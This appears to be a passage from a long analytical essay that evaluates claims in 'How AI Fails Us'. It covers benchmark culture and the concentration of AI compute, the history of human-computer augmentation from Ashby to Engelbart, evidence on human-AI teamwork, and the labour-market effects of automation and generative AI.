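Machine-learning researchers once focused more on the resources a method needed. Koch and Peterson describe the "learning curve", a chart popular in the field's early years that plotted accuracy against the number of training examples. A method that learned from little data looked good on it. Over time, tables that listed only accuracy largely replaced the chart. Such a table would rank a program that scores 91% after $1 million of training above one that scores 90% after $10,000.

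The field rewarded accuracy, but for 25 years this did little to concentrate it. Computers were weak and datasets small, so several families of methods had similar scores and went in and out of fashion. Then AlexNet won the 2012 ImageNet contest. Its design was nearly identical to a network that Yann LeCun had built in 1989, but it had 60 million parameters instead of about 10,000, and its makers trained it on GPUs. Rival methods could not use GPUs or large datasets as effectively, so deep learning gave researchers a way to improve accuracy by using more compute.

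To measure the effect, Koch and Peterson searched their 90,000 papers for keywords belonging to five approaches to AI. They used a statistical model to estimate how fast new papers on each approach appeared and when that rate changed significantly. Papers on deep learning surged from 2013, while the rates for the other approaches stayed roughly flat. Because the field as a whole was growing exponentially, the other approaches' share of it shrank. Koch and Peterson call the result a "monoculture". *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation*, a later version of their paper, describes a "symbiosis" in which benchmarks favoured large neural networks, and researchers found it harder to judge these networks by anything except benchmarks because nobody could easily explain how they worked.

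Other researchers' recollections support much of this account. Gururaja, Bertsch and colleagues interviewed 26 specialists in language processing for *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (2023). Senior researchers remembered DARPA providing "patient money" without requiring results. One said that under Anthony Tether, who became director in 2001, the attitude was "show me the metrics". In *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), the researcher Andrew Gordon Wilson says that without benchmarks such as ImageNet, the field might have taken many more years to accept deep learning, or never accepted it.

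But some of the people Gururaja and colleagues interviewed blamed the same emphasis on scores for the neglect of neural networks until 2011. *Position*, a 2026 conference paper by Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues, makes a similar point. Around 2000, a rival method called the support vector machine did better on the benchmarks of the day, and the field moved towards it. Benchmarks therefore favoured whatever scored best on the available hardware, rather than large networks in particular.

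The evidence from publications shows when deep learning took over, but it can't separate the effect of benchmarks from that of GPUs and large datasets, which arrived at about the same time. It also ends in 2018, before most of the growth in spending. A monoculture of methods is different from a concentration of compute, since a whole field could settle on one method that needs little compute. Lotfi and colleagues connect the two by arguing that measuring progress by small gains on shared tasks makes the returns to compute "unusually direct", so a company that buys more chips can expect a higher score.

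None of this requires competition with humans. DARPA's speech contests compared programs with one another, so Koch and Peterson's account is largely a rival to the one in *How AI Fails Us*. But the two accounts agree that the usual measure of success leaves out the cost of the machine.

### Other explanations

Siddarth and colleagues consider the objection that capitalism, not the AI agenda, is to blame. They reply that the measures companies optimise, such as clicks, are poor guides to long-term profit. That may explain why a social network harms its users, but not who owns the chips. At least four other explanations address chip ownership.

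| Explanation | How it would concentrate compute | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Returns to scale | Larger training runs reliably give better systems, so the biggest spenders lead | Small laboratories matching the leaders with far less compute |
| Military patronage | Defence agencies fund a few favoured groups | Private spending far above government spending |
| Advertising revenue | Search and social media companies already have the data, computers and cash | Leading developers that never relied on advertising |
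| Investor demand | Investors back the boldest promises, and the money buys compute | Investment that follows current sales and ignores such promises |

Returns to scale, which the scaling laws later quantified, explain why compute is worth buying. The other three explanations concern who could afford it, so more than one of the four can be true.

Military patronage explains little about today's spending. Koch and Peterson report that the US government spent more than $6 billion on AI research in 2022, while Google, Microsoft and Meta together spent at least $20 billion. DARPA's lasting contribution was the system of measurement, but its influence has faded even there. Kenneth Church, who once directed language research at the Chinese company Baidu, told Koch and Peterson that "NIST no longer matters", referring to the US standards agency that ran DARPA's tests.

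The advertising explanation fits Google and Meta well. Before deep learning took off, both had huge stores of user data, the computers to process it, and reasons to want better predictions. OpenAI and Anthropic rose without an advertising business and relied on investors instead. But Google was one of Anthropic's investors, so advertising income helped pay for Anthropic too.

### Testing the explanations on cases

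Graduate students at Carnegie Mellon built the chess machine Deep Thought, which beat a grandmaster in 1988. They wanted a machine that would play by itself and defeat the best human, so they fully embraced both autonomy and competition with humans, yet a few students could compete at the top. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's statement that the vision it criticises "necessarily implies" centralised decisions. Returns to scale fit the case better, because extra speed kept improving play until the final step, beating Garry Kasparov, took IBM's money. This reading would be weaker if only the owners of the largest computers had been able to compete earlier, and there is some evidence that this was so, since Cray Blitz, the world computer chess champion for much of the 1980s, ran on a supercomputer. But Deep Thought took the title in 1989 with chips that a student had designed. The case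 also gives Siddarth and colleagues some support, because the prospect of beating the human champion made the last and most expensive improvement worth paying for.

Search engines and social networks are a harder case for the paper's argument. Siddarth and colleagues list both among the technologies that grew out of "alternative visions", because they help people find information and communicate. Yet a few companies dominate both markets, and two of them are now among the largest holders of AI compute. Concentration evidently doesn't require an aim of outperforming people or working without them. This case supports the advertising explanation, along with the advantage of a network that everyone else already uses. Siddarth and colleagues could reply that these services became concentrated only after automated systems began choosing what people see, and the paper does blame such systems for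 polarisation. But they would need evidence that Google and Facebook were small until then, and Google, at least, was the dominant search engine well before the deep-learning boom.

AlphaFold can be used to test whether competition and autonomy caused the concentration of compute. Siddarth and colleagues approve of it because it complements medical researchers, yet a single rich company produced it. On Koch and Peterson's account, protein folding suited DeepMind because it already had a benchmark. Every two years, biologists held a contest called CASP, in which teams predicted the shapes of proteins that laboratories had worked out but not yet published. The biologist Mohammed AlQuraishi remarked that science almost never has such clear objectives and metrics. DeepMind entered twice and won decisively in 2020. As with other benchmarks, success meant accurate prediction, and Koch and Peterson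 note that AlphaFold left biologists no closer to understanding how proteins fold.

AlphaFold is weaker evidence for returns to scale. DeepMind estimated that training it took the equivalent of 100 to 200 GPUs for a few weeks, which a well-funded university could have managed, and within a year a group at the University of Washington had a program that came close to matching it. DeepMind's advantage probably came more from its large team of well-paid specialists than from its compute. Lotfi and colleagues also point out that AlphaFold's second version adapted neural-network designs developed elsewhere, in research on machine translation. Siddarth and colleagues have a reasonable reply, which is that DeepMind had the money and the team because it had promised to build AGI, and this would make AlphaFold a by-product of the ambition they criticise.

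Developers of open-weight models chase the same benchmarks as the closed laboratories and build agents too, but they publish their models' parameters. The same aims can therefore lead to wide access or tight control, depending on whether a company releases its parameters. Training is still expensive, however. Koch and Peterson estimated that training Llama 2, Meta's open model of 2023, cost $1 million to $2 million, which they considered far beyond the reach of academics. They predicted that open models would lag behind the best closed ones as long as scale mattered, and so far they have. This supports the explanation that returns to scale concentrated compute. An open model that matched the leaders after many small groups had trained it on a modest budget would count against that explanation.

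### How much of the causal claim survives

Aiming for autonomy and competition with humans does not necessarily concentrate compute. Chess programmers pursued both aims for decades without concentrating it, and search engines became concentrated without either aim. It is still plausible that the aims add to a concentration that has other main causes, and they could do so in two ways.

Testing is one way that competition and autonomy may have concentrated compute. Benchmarks normally measure what a machine does by itself, so money spent on the machine raises the score, while money spent on teaching people to use it does not. *How AI Fails Us* makes a similar argument. But researchers may test machines alone more for convenience than from a belief in autonomy. Orr and Kang report that researchers in the DARPA programmes came to test their systems every hour, which would be impractical if each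 test required a group of human users.

The other way is through money, because a company that promises to outperform people at most economically valuable work can justify a much larger investment than one that promises a better tool. Orr and Kang argue that results on human examinations serve to generate hype and investment, and cite Google's announcement that its Gemini model had surpassed human performance on MMLU, a test covering 57 subjects. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Culture* (2026) concludes that the benchmarks AI companies choose to highlight serve mainly as market positioning, and that results on many of them are presented as progress towards AGI. Neither study measured whether such claims changed what investors did. Comparing companies with similar sales but different promises would provide better evidence.

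Who sets the tests may matter as much as the aims. Koch told AIhub that about 12 institutions had created the datasets that account for at least half of all dataset use in machine learning. Decisions about tests are therefore concentrated in a few institutions, and this could persist even if compute became cheap.

Returns to scale are the best-supported explanation for the concentration of compute itself. The wealth of existing technology companies and the hopes of investors determined who could take advantage of those returns. A change of aims alone would probably have made a modest difference. Even Copilot, the programming assistant that Siddarth and colleagues preferred to GPT-3, ran on a descendant of GPT-3, so it depended on the same kind of expensive model and on the same company.

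## What became of research on computers that assist people?

In the 1950s and early 1960s, while the first AI researchers were writing programs to prove theorems and play chess, a few others proposed computers that would make people better at thinking. Copilot comes from this tradition, which also led to much of modern computing. Siddarth and colleagues present the work as an alternative to AI that deserved more support, but its founders were less opposed to AI than this account suggests, and two of them expected machines to do a great deal of thinking alone.

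### Three proposals

W. Ross Ashby was a British psychiatrist and a pioneer of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things. *Design for an Intelligence Amplifier* (Ashby, 1956) compares amplifying thought with amplifying physical power. An engine gives a workman about ten thousand times the power of his own muscles, and amplifying thought by the same ratio would give him an IQ of a million.

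Ashby argued that solving a problem means selecting. Any random process will produce the right answer if it runs long enough, so the hard part is picking it out. Suppose he wants a plumber and knows two. Choosing one is a 1-bit selection, but it leads to a much larger one when his secretary finds that plumber's number among 50,000 in the directory, a selection of log₂ 50,000, or 15.6 bits.

Ashby's machine would work in the same way. People state the conditions they want, such as fewer than 100,000 unemployed and fewer than ten violent crimes a week. The machine makes random changes to the system, or to a model of it, and stops only when the conditions hold. Ashby wrote that the process runs "automatically" once the designer has built the machine. He also warned that chess could be a misleading test for a mechanical brain, because moving one piece can abruptly change the value of a position.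 Most natural problems change more smoothly and are easier to search.

In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, the psychologist Licklider (1960) wanted a closer partnership between people and computers. In 1957 he had recorded how he spent his working day and found that about 85% of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think. He once spent several hours making the results of six experiments comparable, then needed only a few seconds to see what he wanted to know. He admitted that he had studied only himself, but he based a division of labour on the result. The computer would do the clerical work between decisions, quickly enough for the person to change the question along the way.

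Licklider thought the partnership might not last. He conceded "dominance in the distant future of cerebration to machines alone", partly to avoid an argument with AI enthusiasts. An Air Force study group had estimated that machines would not do much militarily significant thinking alone before 1980. Licklider took this to leave about five years to develop the partnership and 15 to use it, though he added that the 15 might be 10 or 500.

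Douglas Engelbart, an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute, had the broadest plan. *Augmenting Human Intellect* (Engelbart, 1962) describes an architect designing a house on a screen. The architect's computer "clerk" redraws the hillside as he excavates it, and calculates that one window will reflect sunlight onto the road between 6 and 6:30 on midsummer mornings. Engelbart wanted to improve the whole system of a trained person with tools, language and methods. He thought new tools would be of limited use unless people also changed how they worked.

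| | What the person does | What the machine does |
|---|---|---|
| Ashby | Chooses the conditions that a solution must meet | Searches for the solution and selects it |
| Licklider | Sets goals, forms hypotheses, judges results and handles rare cases | Retrieves, calculates, plots, simulates and tests |
| Engelbart | Directs the work and adapts working methods to the tools | Displays, rearranges, checks and stores the working material |

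Engelbart wanted to build tools for computer programmers first, because they already worked with computers and a program can be tested by running it. Better tools would also help his own researchers, who were programmers themselves, build the next set of tools. He called this feedback "regenerative", and later "bootstrapping".

### The supposed split from AI

Siddarth and colleagues describe this history as a revolt against AI. Engelbart's account, *Workstation History and the Augmented Knowledge Workshop* (1986), and other documents contradict several details in their version.

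| Claim in *How AI Fails Us* | What the evidence shows |
|---|---|
| Engelbart was one of the "favorite grantees" of Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics | Engelbart names the Air Force, ARPA and NASA as his funders, and does not mention Wiener |
| Worry about AI led Engelbart to found a competing project in 1962 | He chose his aim in 1951, before AI had a name, and later looked for common ground with AI researchers |
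| Ashby's vision contrasts with McCarthy's autonomous AI | Ashby's machine finds solutions by itself, and McCarthy co-edited the book that contained his design |
| Licklider funded the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet | He proposed a network in 1963, but his successors built it after he had left ARPA |
| Xerox founded its Palo Alto laboratory, PARC, in 1969 | PARC opened in 1970 |

The first error may be a slip, because the sentence follows a paragraph about Licklider, who did fund Engelbart. But Licklider gave him limited help. He told Engelbart to use a shared computer in Santa Monica, hundreds of miles away, instead of one in Engelbart's own laboratory, and by Engelbart's account the first year was very unproductive. An unexpected offer from Robert Taylor, then at NASA, saved the project. Taylor later moved to ARPA. In Pelkey's *Interview of Joseph Carl Robnett (J.C.R.) Licklider*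 (2016), recorded in 1988, Licklider credited Taylor and Larry Roberts with the network.

The memoir *Joseph Carl Robnett Licklider* traces Licklider's theories of hearing partly to Wiener's mathematics. That influence does not show that Licklider was a disciple of Wiener who left MIT to escape the idea of machines competing with people.

Licklider's office at ARPA funded both AI and research on computers that assist people. Its 1963 grant to MIT supported Minsky's work on AI as well as time-sharing, which lets many people use one computer at once. *J.C.R. Licklider's Vision for the IPTO* (Kita, 2003), a history of the office, reports that eight of the first nine organisations it funded had projects related to time-sharing. Before joining ARPA, Licklider had developed a time-sharing system with John McCarthy and others. His research plan for the library of the future also listed AI as one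 of five areas to study. Engelbart's 1962 report named AI as one of the disciplines his project should borrow from.

Even so, Engelbart had trouble finding support from almost everyone. He recalled that when people in established fields, including AI, put his ideas into their own terms, the results were "remarkably pallid". In his *Letter to Vannevar Bush and Program On Human Effectiveness*, he told Bush, whose 1945 article on a desk for linked documents had inspired him, that for years he had met almost nothing but negative reactions. This looks more like the usual difficulty of a project that falls between disciplines than a defeat by AI.

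### From the 1968 demonstration to personal computers

On 9 December 1968, Engelbart showed his system to a conference audience in San Francisco for 90 minutes. He edited text with a mouse, followed links between documents, and worked on a shared screen with a colleague some 30 miles away, at a time when few people had seen any of this.

Engelbart's laboratory benefited only briefly. It grew to about 45 people by 1976, but from 1974 its sponsors increasingly paid for work that served other organisations' goals. In 1977 the institute transferred the system to a company, Tymshare. He wrote that he could not blame the market for refusing something it was not ready for.

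Engelbart expected people to train for his system, much as they train to drive a car, but researchers at PARC, some of whom had worked for him, wanted office workers to be able to start almost at once. Their Alto computer of 1973 had a screen that could show a page as it would look in print, and each user had one to themselves. Apple's Macintosh brought similar ideas to a mass market in 1984. PARC also did AI research. In the 1970s, Daniel Bobrow of PARC and Terry Winograd of Stanford designed a language there for representing knowledge in AI programs.

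Winograd is the best-known researcher who left AI for this tradition. His program SHRDLU, finished at MIT in 1970, could follow typed English instructions about a simulated table of blocks. In *Understanding Computers and Cognition* (1986), he and Fernando Flores argued that such programs could not be extended to ordinary language, because understanding depends on a shared background that nobody can write out in full. They wanted designers to build tools for conversations between people instead. Winograd later taught human-computer interaction, the study of how people use computers, and supervised Larry Page, who co-founded Google.

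The argument applied to hand-written rules, but language models avoid the problem by learning from large amounts of text. Winograd and Flores's alternative also had problems. Flores's company sold the Coordinator, an office program based on their ideas that had users label messages as requests, promises and so on. The program left the work to people but could still reduce their control over it. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist at PARC, objected in *Do Categories Have Politics?* (1993) that such labels made it easier for organisations to discipline their staff.

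### Direct control or delegation

By the 1990s, researchers in human-computer interaction disagreed about how much a program should do without being asked. Ben Shneiderman of the University of Maryland and Pattie Maes of MIT debated this at two conferences in 1997, and the magazine *interactions* published excerpts as *Direct Manipulation vs. Interface Agents*.

Shneiderman defended direct manipulation, in which people see the objects they are working on, act on them in small reversible steps and see the results immediately. In one of his examples, users searched a film catalogue by moving sliders for year and length while dots on a chart appeared and vanished. He thought people wanted to predict what a computer would do and to feel responsible for the outcome. A program that guesses their intentions makes both harder, and if it makes a mistake, it isn't clear who is to blame.

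Maes replied that this suited trained users with a fixed set of files. Computers were now reaching untrained people, she argued, on networks that changed constantly and held far more than anyone could look through, so these people would have to delegate tasks to software. Her agents learned from what users did. One of her email agents compared each new message with the user's past actions and calculated a confidence score for what to do next. The user set two thresholds for this score. The agent made a suggestion above the lower one and acted above the higher one.

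Maes and Shneiderman were closer in their views than the title of their debate suggests. Maes said that agents needed a good visual interface and should not replace direct manipulation, and Shneiderman accepted automation beneath an interface that users could understand and control. DARPA's pilot's associate had already combined automation with user control by letting pilots decide in advance what it could do on its own.

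Eric Horvitz of Microsoft turned the remaining disagreement into a calculation in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999). Let *p* be the probability that the user wants an action, *g* the benefit of taking it if so, and *c* the cost of taking it if not. In simplified form, the program should act only if

p > c / (c + g)

If a correct guess saves one minute and a wrong one wastes nine, the program should act only when it is more than 90% sure its guess is right. Otherwise it should ask or do nothing. The rule favours Maes's position when mistakes do little harm and Shneiderman's when they do a lot. Its weakness is that it relies on the program's estimate of *p*, the probability that the guess is right, so an overconfident program will act too often.

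### Do people and AI do better together?

In 1998 Garry Kasparov played Veselin Topalov in a chess match in which both could consult a computer. It ended 3–3, although Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 without computers a month earlier. In 2005, two American amateurs using three computers won an online tournament in which grandmasters with computers also played. Kasparov concluded in *The Chess Master and the Computer* (2010) that a good way of working with the machine mattered more than the strength of the player.

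The advantage of pairing a person with a program faded as programs improved. A person helps only by correcting the program's mistakes. Once those are rare and too subtle for people to spot, overruling the program is more likely to hurt than help, so the best policy is to leave it alone. In top-level correspondence chess, where players may use computers and have days for each move, nearly every game is now a draw. This may be partly because chess is a draw with perfect play, which leaves no room for any partner to help. Other tasks may not have this limit.

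The broadest evidence comes from Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone (2024), who combined 106 experiments in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*. They expressed differences in units of standard deviation so that they could compare unlike tasks.

| Comparison | Average difference |
|---|---|
| Person with AI against person alone | 0.64 better |
| Person with AI against the better of the two alone | 0.23 worse |
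| The same, where the person alone beat the AI | 0.46 better |
| The same, where the AI alone beat the person | 0.54 worse |

AI therefore helped people, but on average the combination did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. In one experiment, people spotted fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy, an AI system with 73%, and the two together with 69%. If their mistakes were independent, at least one of them would have been right about 88% of the time (1 − 0.45 × 0.27). The pair could have done much better than the AI alone, but people couldn't tell when to trust it. In another experiment, where people could tell when to trust the AI, they identified birds with 81% accuracy alone, the AI with 73%, and the two together with 90%.

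The experiments dated from 2020 to mid-2023, and in nearly all of them a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Results were better for creating things, such as text or images, than for making decisions, but only about a tenth of the measurements came from creative tasks. The average is weak evidence about a system like Engelbart's, in which people spend months changing how they work.

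More recent studies suggest that results depend heavily on how people and machines share the work. In a randomised trial published in *Nature Medicine* in 2026, Andrew Bean and colleagues gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical problems. Language models working alone named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases, but people using the same models did so in fewer than 35%, no better than people without them. Users often left out important symptoms or missed the model's correct suggestion. The trial used models from 2024, and newer ones may generate better questions for users.

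In MASAI, a Swedish trial of breast-cancer screening with more than 100,000 women, the software offered a second opinion and also scored each scan for risk. Usually one radiologist read the low-risk scans and two read the high-risk ones. Veronica Hernström and colleagues reported in 2025 that this approach found 29% more cancers than the usual reading by two radiologists, with 44% fewer readings. The trial shows that AI improved the service, but it doesn't show whether the radiologists improved on the AI, because it didn't test the software alone.

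Working with AI may also weaken people's own skills. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish clinics that had introduced AI for finding growths during colonoscopies. In examinations done without AI, doctors found growths 28% of the time before it was introduced and 22% afterward. This was a before-and-after comparison, so other changes could have contributed, but the drop is a warning for any system that relies on people to catch a machine's mistakes.

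Engelbart wanted to help programmers first, and the evidence on whether AI helps them has changed quickly. METR's *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* randomly allowed or forbade AI on 246 tasks by 16 developers. The developers took 19% longer with AI, but afterwards believed it had saved them about 20% of their time. In a follow-up that METR described in February 2026, developers from the first study took an estimated 18% less time with AI, although the range of uncertainty included zero. METR thought this probably understated the benefit, because many developers had declined to take part or held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI.

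### Where assistants and coding agents belong

Chat assistants fit Licklider's description well. The person asks, judges the answer and asks again, while the machine retrieves, calculates and drafts. These assistants have also largely removed the obstacle he thought might be the most serious, the difference between human and computer languages.

Coding agents are more like Ashby's machine, because a programmer describes the result and the agent tries changes until the tests pass. Licklider, who noted that people give each other goals but give computers steps, also expected programs that could work out their own steps. In some automated systems of the 1950s, people remained only to do what engineers had failed to automate. Licklider said these systems were not symbiotic and suggested calling them "humanly extended machines", reversing another writer's phrase, "mechanically extended man". A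 programmer who uses an agent to try out three designs before choosing one has the kind of partnership he wanted, but one who spends the day approving an agent's requests for permission is closer to the operators of those systems.

The same software allows both, so we can't tell from the product alone which tradition it belongs to. AI companies have also adopted Engelbart's bootstrapping, since their programmers use coding agents to build the next models. Engelbart wanted to know whether new tools made a programmer more effective, and he was willing to give a team about a year to find out. AI companies usually measure the agents instead, and most of the benchmarks don't involve a programmer.

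## Do machines built to match humans leave workers worse off?

If an agent can pass a benchmark without a programmer's help, an employer might use it instead of a programmer. In *The Turing Trap*, the Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson (2022) argued that too much effort on "human-like" AI could leave most people with less money and power than they might have had. By human-like AI he means machines that reproduce what people can already do, as opposed to ones that do what people can't.

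### The Turing Trap

The argument has three steps:

1. Workers lose bargaining power. They can ask for better pay because their employer can't produce anything without them. A machine that is a close substitute gives the employer an alternative, which can hold down pay even for workers who keep their jobs.
2. Lost economic power becomes lost political power. Income moves to the people who own the machines, and they can use it to influence governments.
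3. The losers can't change the outcome. A fully automated economy could in principle share its income with everyone, but people whose work nobody needs have little to bargain with. What they receive depends on whoever controls the technology.

Brynjolfsson also links human-like AI to concentration, but for a different reason than Siddarth and colleagues. Most useful knowledge used to be in people's heads, and no one person knew enough to run even a medium-sized business, so companies had to spread decisions and income among many people. Once the knowledge is in a machine, a company can own it, copy it and sell it. He wrote that this makes concentrated power possible but not inevitable.

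The first step is ordinary economics, while the other two are more speculative. Brynjolfsson's precedent for the third step is free trade. Economists had proposed that the winners should compensate workers who lost their jobs to imports, but the winners gained political power and didn't compensate them. However, pensioners have a great deal of influence in many democracies because they vote, even though most of them don't work. American voters also still have influence over AI. The November 2026 midterm elections swung partly on a backlash against its rapid build-out, according to Reuters' *Fed's Barr* (2026). This doesn't refute Brynjolfsson, because he was describing what might happen once machines had replaced far more people.

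### Why the incentives favour automation

Brynjolfsson accepts that automation raises productivity and doesn't object to it as such, but he thinks three groups have too much incentive to choose it over augmentation.

Researchers like to copy human abilities partly because philosophers kept listing things that computers would never do. A human ability also makes a convenient project for a graduate student, because people have already shown that the task is possible and useful. For managers, wages are usually the largest cost, and swapping a machine into an existing process is easier than redesigning it. The effect of a swap is also easier to measure, since the manager can compare the same task before and after.

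Governments add to this through taxes. In 2021 the top US federal rate was 37% on wages but 20% on long-term capital gains. Brynjolfsson imagines two ventures that each make $1 billion in profit, one with a thousand employees and one with none. The second brings in much less tax because it pays no wages, which would be subject to payroll and income tax. This example mostly shows what the government loses, since the first venture pays a thousand people on top of making its profit and so generates more income to tax. A firm's own incentive is easier to see in a single job. An American employer pays 7.65% in payroll tax on a salary of $100,000, so the worker costs $107,650. A machine that does the same job for $105,000 saves the firm money, although it costs more than the salary.

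Brynjolfsson also thinks automation is the less valuable choice in the long run. He imagines an inventor in ancient Greece automating all the work of the day, from herding sheep to weaving tunics. The Greeks would have had plenty of leisure but nothing like modern health or living standards, because most of the growth since then has come from new goods and services. This is an argument against automating existing work without creating anything new, which nobody proposes, and it gives no way to judge how much automation is too much.

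### Displacement and reinstatement

Daron Acemoglu, who co-wrote *How AI Fails Us*, and Pascual Restrepo had already developed a way to analyse such effects. Their *Automation and New Tasks* (2019) treats production as a set of tasks, each done by people or machines. Automation moves a task from people to machines, which Acemoglu and Restrepo call displacement. It also makes production cheaper, which can increase demand for the tasks that people still do. New technology sometimes creates new tasks for people as well, an effect they call reinstatement.

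An invented example shows how these effects combine. Suppose making a product takes ten tasks, each task earns a tenth of the revenue, and people do eight of the tasks. If revenue is $100, workers get $80.

| What happens next | Workers' share | Revenue | Workers get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines take over two tasks and are barely cheaper than people | 60% | $110 | $66 |
| Machines take over two tasks and are far cheaper than people | 60% | $150 | $90 |
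| As in the first case, but two new tasks for people then replace two of the machines' tasks | 80% | $110 | $88 |

Machines harm workers most when they are only just good enough to replace them, because much better machines would also make the economy much richer. As long as there are other tasks for people to do, workers are therefore better off if developers aim to far exceed human performance than if they aim to match it.

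Acemoglu and Restrepo used American industry data to estimate the size of each effect. They attributed the slower growth of employment over the previous three decades to faster displacement, especially in manufacturing, along with weaker reinstatement and slower productivity growth. In *Tasks, Automation, and the Rise in U.S. Wage Inequality* (2022), they estimated that automation accounted for 50 to 70% of the changes in the US wage structure (how much different groups earn relative to one another) between 1980 and 2016. Workers who specialised in routine tasks in industries that automated quickly fell behind the rest.

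Critics of AI often cite this estimate, but very little of the technology it covers was AI. Most of it was industrial robots, other automatic machinery and ordinary software, and the period studied ended six years before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The estimate is good evidence that automation can hurt large groups of workers for decades, but it doesn't show whether AI researchers made this worse by measuring their programs against people.

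### Automation that helps other workers

Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2023) replied directly to Brynjolfsson in *The Turing Transformation*. They argued that a machine built to replace one person's skill may make other people's skills more valuable. In their model, a job consists of two tasks, one that few people can do and one that almost anyone can do. Only people with the rarer skill can get the job. If a machine takes over the task that requires it, the job opens up to almost everyone else.

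Agrawal and colleagues' clearest case is taxi driving. London's taxi drivers study for three or four years to memorise the city's streets, and digital maps now let anyone with a phone navigate as well as they do. Taxi drivers' wages fell, but the United States had about 200,000 professional taxi and limousine drivers in 2018, and more than ten times as many people drove for Uber alone when Agrawal and colleagues were writing.

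Suppose a town has 100 drivers who know the streets and earn $200 a day. Another 200 people drive well but would get lost, so they earn $120 a day in other jobs. A navigation app then lets all 300 work as drivers. With more drivers competing for passengers, each takes in $160 a day and pays for the app out of that.

| | Before the app | App costs $10 a day | App costs $40 a day |
|---|---|---|---|
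| Each of the 100 who know the streets | $200 | $150 | $120 |
| Each of the 200 others | $120 | $150 | $120 |
| All 300 workers together | $44,000 | $45,000 | $36,000 |
| The app's owner | $0 | $3,000 | $12,000 |

If the app costs $10 a day, it replaces the skill of the first group, who lose $50 each, and helps the second group, who gain $30 each. Workers as a whole earn slightly more, and their earnings are more equal. If it costs $40 a day, the second group gains nothing and the app's owner takes the benefit. Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and call it an open question whether the owners of AI will have enough market power to capture the value. Their optimism therefore depends partly on competition between AI companies, and so on how concentrated the industry is.

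The model also supports part of Brynjolfsson's argument. If every available worker already has the scarce skill, the machine helps none of them, and wages can fall. Skilled workers can also lose pay without the employer ever buying the machine. If they earn well above what they could get elsewhere, the machine may be cheaper than keeping them at their current pay, and the threat of buying it may force them to accept less.

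Agrawal and colleagues also point out that technologies meant to assist people can leave some workers worse off. Personal computers grew out of Engelbart's work, and the internet does things that no person could do, yet both mainly benefited well-educated workers. Computers also displaced many clerks and bookkeepers in the middle of the income range. Because "one person's substitute is another's complement", the economists concluded that whose skills a technology affects matters more than whether it automates or augments.

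This example depends on how one classifies computers, as Agrawal and colleagues admit. Acemoglu and Restrepo count much of the same software as automation, and treat its effect on clerks as evidence that automation does harm. The two sides agree about what happened to the clerks but not about which kind of technology the computer was. If economists can't settle that looking back over forty years, a researcher choosing a project has little chance of knowing in advance which kind it will produce.

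### Young workers in exposed jobs

The best-known evidence on how generative AI, which produces text, images or code, affects workers comes from the records of the payroll company ADP. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) uses them to compare jobs by their exposure to AI, meaning how many of their tasks AI could affect. Software development and customer service are among the most exposed. After adjusting for changes that affected whole firms, the paper finds that by September 2025 employment of workers aged 22 to 25 had fallen by 16% in the most exposed jobs relative to less exposed ones. Employment of experienced workers had held steady.

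They updated the results in August 2026 in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*. On a simpler measure, the gap had grown from 15% in July 2025 to 19% in June 2026. These figures are relative, so if employment of young people in less exposed jobs had grown by 5%, a gap of 19% would mean a fall of about 15% in the exposed jobs. Most of the change came from firms hiring fewer young people rather than dismissing them, and there was no sign of widespread job losses across the economy.

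Brynjolfsson and his co-authors think AI may well be part of the cause. The gap kept widening long after interest rates had peaked, and it remains when they leave out technology firms. But they list reasons for doubt. The gap shrinks once they account for education, some of the differences began before many people used generative AI, and the gap is larger in ADP's data than in national surveys. They describe the results as patterns, not as estimates of what AI caused.

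Other studies appear to contradict this. In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) examined American unemployment from June to August 2026, when they expected any effect on new graduates to be easiest to see. Unemployment among recent graduates had not jumped compared with earlier summers, or risen significantly compared with older graduates or young people without degrees. Including people who wanted a job but weren't counted as unemployed raised the rate by nearly two percentage points, but there was still no significant increase in 2026. EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that in October Yale's Budget Lab also found no clear link between AI use and employment.

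These findings can be reconciled. A graduate who can't find work as a programmer and takes a job in a shop lowers employment in exposed jobs without raising unemployment. Young people could therefore be losing access to certain careers while the unemployment rate hardly changes. French data suggest the same. *Generative AI*, an October 2026 Banque de France study by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, found that permanent hires of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022. Fewer contracts were also ending, and firms that used AI heavily did not differ significantly from others in total employment.

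In the American payroll data, young people's employment fell in occupations that rely on knowledge from textbooks and written procedures, which language models can learn, while experienced workers' employment rose in occupations that rely on knowledge gained through practice. This fits Brynjolfsson's idea that workers lose power when their knowledge moves into machines. It fits less well with the hope that AI will open skilled jobs to people without the skill, because employers seem to be hiring fewer beginners.

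### Labour's share of income and productivity

The labour share is the percentage of output that goes to workers as pay and benefits. In the third quarter of 2026 it was 52.7% in US businesses outside farming, the lowest since the series began in 1947, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). A measure that covers the whole economy but leaves out the earnings of the self-employed also reached a low, with employees' pay and benefits at 49.6% of gross domestic income, according to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026). 2026 could be the only year since 1929 in which they made up less than half.

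Generative AI can't explain most of this decline because most of it happened earlier. The business measure was 66.2% in late 1960 and has mostly been between 54% and 57% since 2010, according to figures in Phillips (2026), *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*. At least nine of the 13.5 percentage points lost since 1960 had therefore disappeared more than a decade before ChatGPT. Older kinds of automation, foreign trade, weaker unions and the growing market power of large firms may explain some of that earlier decline.

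AI may have contributed to the latest fall in labour's share of income even if it hasn't replaced any workers. Spending on data centres raises the profits of companies that make the chips and equipment, and higher profits lower labour's share. The national figures can't separate this effect from that of automation.

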